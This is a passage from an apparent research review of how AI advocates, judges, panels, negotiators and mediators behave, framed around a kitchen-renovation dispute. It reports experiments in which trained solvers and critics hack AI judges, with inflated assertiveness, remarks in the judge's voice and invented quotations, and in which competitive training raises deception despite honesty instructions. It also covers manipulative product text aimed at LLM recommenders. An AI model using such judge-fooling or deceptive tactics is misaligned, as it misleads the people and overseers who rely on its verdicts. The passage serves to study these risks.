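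Debate can also fail because of the judge's own reasoning. In a review of 12 logic puzzles that the strongest judge got wrong, the judge had made its own logical error in 11, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. The homeowner's advocate could similarly explain the mistake in the contractor's schedule correctly and still lose.

### How much does rebuttal contribute?

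Debate might help because each side exposes the other's errors, or simply because the judge sees the evidence for both answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) distinguished between these explanations using reading questions like those in the earlier experiment. A small Llama model argued, and a version of GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human verdicts, judged.

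With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. When it judged a separate consultant for each answer and averaged the two results, accuracy rose to 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together raised accuracy to 75%, even though neither consultant had seen the other's speech. Accuracy reached 77% in a debate, where each side could reply to the other.

Most of the improvement thus came from hearing both sides, and rebuttal can account for at most the last two points. Those two points may instead reflect the different training that debaters and consultants received. Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four points and nearly doubled the number of words the model quoted from the story, while training it as a consultant brought no such gain.

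Other experiments also found little benefit from further rounds. In Khan and colleagues' tests, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate as the debate continued. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

Poor rebuttals may be part of the reason. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had not properly rebutted its opponent. These results suggest that in the kitchen dispute, most of the benefit comes from a competent submission from each side. But both debaters in the reading tests had the full text of the story. If the contractor's submission includes a document the homeowner didn't expect, the homeowner may need to reply to put it in context.

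### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues used more recent models and gives a clearer idea of when an opponent is useful. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of that model, the critic, either agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, with nothing hidden from it. The researchers scored verdicts on right and wrong solutions separately and averaged the two scores, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

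The table shows how much the critic improved that score, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached the right verdict.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge's own checks, no critic | Judge's own checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
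| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points, so the significant gains range from about 7 to 16 points. Neither of the last two results differs significantly from zero.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's speech instead of testing it. These differences may explain the gains, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, so the gains may instead reflect general ability.

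Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, adding the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic's first speech accounted for nearly all of the gain, and removing later rebuttals made no measurable difference. But the critic had seen the solution before giving that speech, so even the first speech was a response.

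An advocate's objection in a dispute is less informative than this critic's. The critic could agree, so its decision to object was evidence that something was wrong. The homeowner's advocate will object to the contractor's claim whether or not the claim is sound, so the arbitrator learns nothing from the fact that it objected. The arbitrator has to check the content of the objection, and the last two judges in the table checked much less often once a critic was present.

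### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge may also come to a debate with a mistaken belief. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The human judges were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

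The table compares their accuracy with that of model judges that were not told what to believe. The last column gives the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the debate had no effect.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
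| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

People who heard the debate improved by 16 points, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. A separate group who heard a single consultant went from 51% to 49%, so the two groups ended about nine points apart. Among the large models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, though that result was just short of statistical significance. The large models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve, but the debate easily misled the small Gemma model.

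The researchers also instructed the judge models to start with either a true or a false belief. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate slightly strengthened both beliefs. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it started with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it started with the false one. These effects nearly canceled out in the average, which went from 52% before the debate to 51% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, improving from 4% to 20% when it started with the false belief, but it still got most of those questions wrong.

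An instructed belief differs from a model's own leaning, partly because the model may think it is supposed to keep playing the role it was given. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that evenly matched advocates will correct a deciding model's prejudice.

### Better verdicts do not prove that manipulation cancels out

When both debaters are copies of one model, an even split of wins is not evidence that manipulation cancels out, and neither was the near-tie between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But these debates can show whether the right answer wins more often than the wrong one. In Khan and colleagues' debates with model judges, the right answer won 76% of the time. In the other 24%, a debater persuaded the judge of the wrong answer despite facing an equally skilled opponent.

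The baseline also has to be the same judge's verdict on the same evidence without advocates. A judge that has not read the story is the wrong baseline because the debaters' quotations supply information it lacks. In the reading test, GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it read the story itself and 75.6% when it relied on the debate. Kenton and colleagues also found that every judge did best when it read the hidden article directly.

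That 17-point shortfall reflects both the effect of advocacy and the loss of everything the debaters did not quote. The comparison is cleaner in tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. In those tasks, debate helped some judges and harmed others, so equally skilled advocates did not reliably leave the judge with the answer it would have reached alone. When GPT-5.2 improved, debate had moved it from its original view toward the truth, which is a better result than if the advocates' influence had cancelled out exactly.

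A small net change can also hide large changes in individual outcomes, as the average did in the six invented awards. If advocacy corrected ten wrong verdicts in a hundred and reversed ten right ones, accuracy would stay the same, but the outcome would change for 20 parties who should have won.

Two equally skilled advocates might also bring an arbitrator closer to a fair figure, such as the $12,000 in the kitchen dispute, but experiments in which the judge must choose between a right answer and a wrong one do not measure how close a figure is to the fair one.

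### Panels of judges

Taking a vote among several judges may correct some of a single judge's errors. In Khan and colleagues' reading tests, a majority vote of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy by about four points. Combining the verdicts of six people, with more weight on confident verdicts, raised human accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

The human result probably overstates what a panel could do in arbitration. Each person read a separately generated debate on the same question, so a poor choice of quotations in one debate did not affect the others. Members of an arbitration panel would all read the same two submissions, so if the homeowner's advocate missed the moisture reading, every member would miss it too.

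Carro and colleagues found a smaller benefit from human voting. After a debate, groups of people were right 62.5% of the time with a simple vote and 65.3% when they weighted votes by confidence. Both were significant improvements on the groups' accuracy before the debate, but individuals in the same pool were right about 61% of the time without any vote. Discussion among the human judges did not improve accuracy further.

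The researchers formed panels of three or seven model judges and told some members to start with a true belief and others with a false one, with the two groups differing in size by one. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Requiring a panel of three to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Accuracy fell during the discussion even when most members started with the true belief, from 93% to 82%.

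Members in the minority often gave way to the majority. In three-member panels of identical models with no consensus requirement, they abandoned right answers more often (26% of the time) than wrong ones (18%). Panels that mixed different models showed the reverse pattern. During discussion, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in seven-member mixed panels and fell from 51% to 48% in identical panels of the same size. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may not have come from the different models alone.

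None of these tests used advocates of unequal strength. When one advocate is stronger, taking a majority vote among several judges could increase that advocate's advantage. Suppose the case is evenly balanced and each judge independently has a 60% chance of siding with the stronger advocate. A majority of seven such judges would side with that advocate 71% of the time. The panel would be more consistent than a single judge, but the party with the weaker advocate would lose more often.

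## Training experiments: both sides learn to win over the same judge

If an arbitration body announces which model will decide its cases, companies that sell AI advocates can train their products against copies of that model on thousands of practice disputes. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Experiments that train both sides against one unchanging AI judge are the closest laboratory match to a dispute in which both advocates have trained against the deciding model.

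Unlike best-of-N, training lets the advocate carry what it has learned into the next case. Over many rounds, it can develop behavior that the original model would almost never have produced. This makes it more likely to find the rare flaws that could give a judge's errors a heavy tail.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model to play two roles. As the solver, the model answered a competition mathematics problem. As the critic, it argued that the solver's answer was wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the answer and the critique and judged whether the answer was right. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

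The judge ruled eight times on each exchange, and each side's reward was the fraction of rulings in its favor. If the judge accepted the answer six times, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, not to set the rewards.

To measure how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. Then

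MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose a judge reads 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If it accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, 87% of its verdicts are correct and its MCC is 0.69. If the solver then learns to get nearly every answer accepted, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones. It would still be correct 71% of the time, but its MCC would fall to 0.15. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, so researchers can use it to detect judge hacking by either side.

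Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's answers became more assertive, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of them included remarks in the voice of the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

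With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not fall after its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on an AI judge. The stable MCC matters more to disputants than the two extra points of accuracy, because disputants depend on the judge's verdicts, not on how much mathematics the solver has learned.

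Some of the delay in judge hacking may come from slower training, because training with a critic had a quarter of the learning rate of training without one, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

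The researchers also checked whether the two sides were still improving, since a steady win rate could mean that both had stopped or that both were improving at the same pace. They matched each version of the solver with slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the solver after about 40%, with no clear cycles afterward. The researchers saw this only under a rule that they had imposed on the contest.

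### The word limit that kept the contest even

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored longer text. Accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The two advocates failed to offset each other even though they began as the same model and trained together. Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to speaking second, which lets it adapt its attack to the solution, whereas the solver has to write something that will withstand any attack. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

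They limited everything except the solver's original solution to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A critic that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess, though its private reasoning could be any length. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a word limit on the critic could block substantive criticism and let flaws through. A homeowner's advocate can say in 150 words that the contractor left out a moisture reading, but it may need far more to explain a subtle mistake in his analysis of the delay. An arbitration body could easily adopt word limits, much as courts limit pages, but these would address only one weakness, and some judges, such as Gemini 3 Pro, don't seem to have it.

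The training reward overrode the instructions given to both critics and solvers. The critic's standard instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. Solvers told to give convincing wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly instead, apparently because right answers won more easily. An arbitration rule that tells AI advocates to be candid may therefore have little effect on products trained to win.

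### A rebuttal helps when the judge is weak

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The solver fooled this judge very quickly when it had no opponent. A critic slowed the decline in MCC, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. With this rebuttal, the solver's accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal did not help when the judge was stronger, much as in the experiments with untrained debaters.

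The speeches were poor examples of advocacy. In front of the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal, so a right of reply may improve verdicts even when it makes the exchange nastier.

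In a preliminary test, the judge read two of the solver's solutions to the same problem, without any critique, and chose which was better. The solver learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time. Arbitration in which each side files one document and never answers the other could have a similar problem. The parallel is loose, though, because two solutions can give the same answer, while the contractor and the homeowner want opposite outcomes.

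Being able to identify the correct answer was also not enough to win over the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial judgment.

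### Conflicting evidence on trained critics

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar design that turned out worse for the judge. The experiment trained a Qwen model as both solver and critic on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections that a weaker judge accepted, and judge hacking increased.

Kenton and colleagues point out that this model could already solve most of the problems before training, and the judge could already grade most of the solutions. They think this led the other team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticize solutions. If a model has little mathematics left to learn, persuasion may be the main remaining way to gain reward. But Kenton and colleagues' critic also came to dominate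 when it had no word limit, even on harder problems, so task difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used best-of-N on both sides instead of training, which takes more compute. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side submitted the version that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems with no critic, choosing more selectively made the solver win more often but give fewer right answers. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

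Choosing the critic's most persuasive critique instead of a random one did not measurably change the solver's accuracy. If that holds in disputes, the homeowner needs a competent reply far more than a heavily optimized one. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Arcadia Alignment suspects that optimizing the critic may matter only against a more heavily optimized solver.

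Writing all these versions cost about $500 per question. A party could afford that in a dispute over $20,000, if it had a copy of the judge to test the versions on.

### Better judges are harder to fool

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) examined how fast and how far one-sided training fools different judges. The solvers were small Qwen2.5 models working on school mathematics problems, and the judges answered whether each solution was correct. The table shows results for the smaller solver, which has half a billion parameters and initially solved 33% of the test problems. The number after each judge's name is its size in billions of parameters. A judge counts as half fooled when it accepts half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected.

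| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Average steps until half fooled | Solver's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 19 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 19 | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 39 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 26 | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 44 | 30% |
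| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 192 (estimate) | 33% |

Within each model family, training fooled the larger judge less, but size was a poor predictor across families. A better predictor was how reliably a judge rated right answers above wrong ones before training began. An arbitration body could measure this on test cases before choosing a model.

In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, judge hacking went faster when the judge had a larger lead in ability over the advocate, the opposite of what one might expect. For example, the 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller solver than the 7B judge had over a solver three times as large, but the 3B judge was half fooled 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that the quality of the judge matters more than its lead over the advocate. But the study had too few pairings of solver and judge (12) to formally separate the two explanations. It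 also included only one judge smaller than its solver, and that judge was about as good at mathematics as the solver.

### Small gains and more deception

Competition can also affect how truthful the submissions are. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers with different biographies chose between them. The model then trained on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the campaign statements and social media posts for disinformation.

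The table shows how the models trained with text feedback performed against either the original model or a copy trained only on the readers' choices.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Win rate against the other trained copy | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 49.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 50.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
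| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 50.7% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 51.6% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 53.6% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 49.5% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training brought small gains against an untrained rival, and most of these gains shrank when the rival had also trained. Training also increased deception in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful, and this increase did not depend on who the rival was. Two advocates tuned to the same arbitrator might likewise have nearly even odds of winning but give the arbitrator a less truthful case file.

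The changes in deception were small in absolute terms and inconsistent. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. The 6.3% sales gain and 14% rise in deceptive marketing that appear together in the paper's abstract come from different training methods. The gains in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches 56.2% of the time.

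A sales pitch also differs from a legal submission because no opponent answers it. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description, and nobody in the experiment could object. In a dispute, a homeowner can object to a false claim about her own kitchen, so deception may be less effective.

### What real disputants could do

In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the solver and the critic shared one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so both roles drew on the same abilities. Rival companies would not share weights, and one side might train its advocate while the other did not. In preliminary runs where the critic was not trained, the results were similar to or worse than those with no critic. If this carries over to disputes, an ordinary chatbot would give the homeowner little protection against an advocate tuned to the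 arbitrator. Arcadia Alignment's results are more encouraging for her, but they came from selecting among a few dozen drafts, which is much milder than sustained training.

Limited access to the judge is another obstacle. Wang's solvers received 64 scores per training step, so it took about 1,200 scores before even the two weakest judges in the table were half fooled. The contractor will get only one award, for his one dispute. He could practice only on a copy of the judge, which he might get if the arbitrator ran on a public model. A company with thousands of customers could learn from the awards in its disputes with them, but much more slowly.

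Practicing against one model can also help an advocate fool a different one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found that wrong answers from a solver trained against a Qwen judge also fooled judges from other model families. A panel that accepted an answer only when Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Wang found a weaker effect. Answers that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and answers that fooled larger Qwen judges had only partial success against it. Keeping the arbitrator's identity secret would therefore make practice harder, but couldn't be relied on to make it useless.

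An advocate may not need many past cases to learn what sways a judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, mathematical skill carried over to new problems much less well, but the ability to convince the judge declined less. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors across many problems, while the mathematics needed differs from one problem to the next.

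A party can also improve its instructions to an advocate without training the model. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, began with 35 sets of debating instructions. Over 20 generations, they held tournaments, discarded the less successful half of the instructions of most types, and had a model write variations on the rest. The debates concerned stories that the judge could not read. Instructions that won more often generally also led to more accurate verdicts when both sides used them. But in one example run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations.

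The judge can also be made harder to fool. When the judge in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* had to write its own answer before assessing the solver's, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers instead of 72%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem itself, and it made the smallest judge worse on programming tasks.

An AI arbitrator could similarly draft a provisional award from the contract, photographs and invoices before reading either side's argument, and an AI mediator could draft a settlement proposal the same way. But unlike an arithmetic problem, the dispute would have no exact answer, and both drafts would depend on the documents the parties had sent.

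## Experiments outside the courtroom: product recommendations, bargaining and mediation

When a shopper asks a chatbot which face cream to buy, the model reads rival sellers' descriptions and picks a product, much as a judge picks between two parties. Sellers have started to rewrite their descriptions to influence that choice, a practice called *generative engine optimization*. Because many sellers compete for one recommendation, researchers can gradually increase the number who optimize and measure how the benefit to each one changes. In a two-party dispute, they can only compare what happens when neither side, one side or both sides optimize.

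### Nine sellers with the same claim

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one skincare product from a list of ten. One product came from a well-known brand, the incumbent, and the other nine from fictional brands. All ten had the same ingredients, price and customer rating. When every description was neutral, the models chose the incumbent in all 670 trials. But in head-to-head comparisons, a fictional brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to be chosen half the time.

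The researchers then added an invented claim of clinical evidence to the descriptions of some fictional brands, but left the incumbent's description neutral.

| Fictional brands making the claim | Incumbent's share of recommendations | Payoff to each brand making the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | |
| 1 | 19.8% | +0.802 |
| 3 | 55.0% | +0.150 |
| 6 | 75.4% | +0.041 |
| 9 | 93.8% | +0.007 |

A brand's payoff is its chance of being recommended with the claim minus its chance without it. Fictional brands that made no claim while rivals did received no recommendations in 1,414 trials, so each optimizer's payoff is an equal share of what the incumbent lost. With three optimizers, for example, the incumbent lost 45% of recommendations and each optimizer gained 15%.

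Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody did. The comparison is loose because when no fictional brand made the claim, none received any recommendations, so 0.7% each was a slight improvement.

With nine optimizers, the incumbent recovered 99.4% of Claude Sonnet's recommendations, 96.2% of GPT-4o-mini's and 84.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The nine claims had largely canceled out, which restored the models' preference for the familiar name. That preference wasn't based on merit, because the products were identical and a model that considered only the merits would have recommended each one about 10% of the time. In the kitchen dispute, two equally impressive expert reports on the delay might likewise cancel out and return a strict arbitrator to its usual $7,000.

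Suspicion could also explain the incumbent's recovery. If nine products make the same clinical claim, the one that doesn't may look more trustworthy. Claude Sonnet did seem to distrust extravagant claims. When one fictional brand competed directly with the incumbent, the brand won 55% of the time with a moderate claim and 9% with a much bolder one. With GPT-4o-mini, the bolder claim instead raised the brand's win rate from 69% to 93%. The experiment can't distinguish suspicion from indifference, but the difference matters to a disputant because an indifferent judge would ignore two matching exaggerations, while a suspicious one would penalize whoever exaggerated more.

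The claims may also have canceled out so completely because all nine brands used the same kind of language. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, found that the best way to rewrite a page changes as more rivals optimize theirs. They trained a model to read the competing documents before choosing how to rewrite, and it did better than existing methods. A legal advocate that has seen the other side's submission might also find a way to stand out. By contrast, *E-GEO* (2025) reports that automatic optimization for five recommending models led to a shared rewriting strategy that worked across models and products. If competing legal advocates also settled on one strategy, neither would gain much from it.

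The same study tested a simple safeguard, an added instruction to flag questionable content. This put openly manipulative text at a disadvantage, and the optimized text then tended to become ordinary, non-manipulative prose. An arbitration body could add such an instruction at almost no cost, though it might do little against a selective account of the facts.

A model's leaning toward one party also has no effect if that party's material never reaches the model. In a small test, Chu and Hou used a search tool to choose which products the model would see. When the tool passed on only five of the ten products, and no brand was optimizing, the incumbent never made the list, so its share fell from 100% to zero. Its share returned to 100% when the tool passed on all ten. The test used one basic search method, but an AI arbitrator that searches a long case file and reads only the top results could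 miss the moisture reading in the same way.

### When every seller loses

An earlier experiment fits the prisoner's dilemma better. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, asked two AI search engines to choose among four competing products and varied how many of the product pages contained manipulative text. A seller gained by manipulating the engine no matter how many rivals were already doing so. But when all four did it, every seller received fewer recommendations than when none did. One of the engines, Perplexity running Claude 3 Opus, often refused to recommend anything when several pages were manipulative.

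In a related test, the researchers also saw a model return to its default when choosing among tools for fetching news. Claude 3 Opus normally chose a neutral tool that drew on many outlets. A single manipulative competitor could change that choice, but when several competed, the model went back to the neutral tool or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral tool. Competitors always had a reason to keep manipulating it, although together they were selected less often. These models are more than two years old, so the success rates may not apply to current ones.

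In a dispute over $20,000, the parties cannot both lose the award. If both manipulate an AI arbitrator, the harm would have to take another form, such as a less truthful case file or the expense of a human rehearing. Mediation is closer to the sellers' situation, because if the mediator fails to produce a proposal that both sides accept, both have to pay for a trial.

### Bargaining with unequal agents

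Two AI advocates can also negotiate directly, with no third party to persuade. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and real estate, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budget levels, and the two agents had up to 30 rounds to agree on a price.

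To measure the cost of a weaker agent, the researchers compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal. A buyer using DeepSeek-R1 got 6.1% off the retail price from a seller using the same model. Buyers with weaker models got 3.0% to 5.1% off and paid about 1% to 2% more on average. When the seller had the weaker model, the DeepSeek-R1 buyer got 11% to 17% off, and the seller received about 7% to 14% less. Since the seller's costs stayed the same, its profit would have fallen by a larger percentage than its price.

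A better model helped sellers more than it helped buyers. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. The same gap in ability between two AI advocates could therefore matter more when it favors one side of a dispute than when it favors the other.

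Some losses came from an agent's own mistakes rather than its opponent's skill. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, exceeded its client's budget 11.8% of the time. Several buyer agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price. Average discounts were almost nine points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest, even though every buyer agent had instructions to get the lowest price it could. A homeowner who tells her advocate that she could afford $18,000 may pay more for that reason alone.

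People may not realize that a weak agent has cost them money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' real belongings and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, while in the other two each participant had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model got objectively better outcomes, but those with the weaker one did not notice their disadvantage. If disputants are equally unaware, they will have little reason to switch to a better advocate.

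### The same agent on both sides

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides a good test of whether giving both parties the same agent makes bargaining fair. The study ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew whether demand for a product would be high or low negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a seller who did not. The agents had ten rounds to agree, and if they failed, neither earned anything.

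The table shows the buyer's average share of the joint profit for each pairing of the three companies' best models. The share for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 was calculated from the averages Liang and Xu report.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 as seller | Gemini-3-Pro as seller | Qwen3-Max as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

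When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer's share of the profit ranged from 38% to 91%. Two copies of Qwen3-Max were equally skilled, yet the one selling received 9%. The contractor and the homeowner could also use the same product and get a lopsided settlement, if that product argues better for people claiming money than for people resisting a claim. The bias would come from the product rather than from a neutral third party, and buying better software would not necessarily remove it.

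These matched pairs were a poor guide to the mixed ones. GPT-5.2 took 38% when buying from itself and 66% when buying from Qwen3-Max. When Qwen3-Max bought from itself, the buyer took 91%, which could mean that the model is a tough buyer, a soft seller or both. The mixed pairs suggest that it is both, since it got the highest share of any buyer from each seller and kept the lowest share of any seller against each buyer. A single rating of an advocate's strength would hide this difference between roles, so a useful audit has to test each product in both roles and against its likely opponents.

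The choice of provider affected the split about as much as capability did. When two companies' best models swapped roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the companies. When GPT-5.2 swapped roles with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the share changed by 17 points. The differences between providers persisted when the agents could exchange only numerical offers, so they don't depend entirely on persuasive writing. In the legal trials, by contrast, advocates could influence the judge only through their submissions.

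Patience had the largest effect. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal would lose with every extra round. In the mixed pairs, the buyer took 81% on average when only the seller was very impatient, and 46% when only the buyer was. In the negotiations between identical models, the main experimental factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained share. The rest of the variation came from other things, including the provider and chance.

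A party can tell its agent to be patient even if it needs the money urgently, so a good instruction might make up for a weaker model. But the best instruction varied with the model and the role. Each agent also had access to the other's patience setting, which opponents in a real dispute would normally keep secret.

More capable models mainly increased the total value of the deals and avoided losses. The weakest tier of models accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the best models. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models without built-in reasoning, accepted most of these contracts. A program that checks each deal against the client's limits before the agent accepts it could prevent many such losses without making the agent better at bargaining.

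### Aggression before an AI mediator

Adding a mediator to the negotiation does not make the parties' tactics cancel out. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated mediation in 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. DeepSeek-V3 played all the parties and the mediator. The mediator received the established facts, drafted a proposal and discussed it with the parties for up to five rounds before making a final one. Mediation succeeded only if every party accepted the final proposal.

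The researchers told either one randomly chosen party or all parties to follow a particular style. A competing party put its own interests first and tried to dominate, while an avoiding party withdrew from the conflict.

| Style | Success rate, one party follows it | Success rate, all parties follow it |
|---|---|---|
| No assigned style | 82% | 82% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
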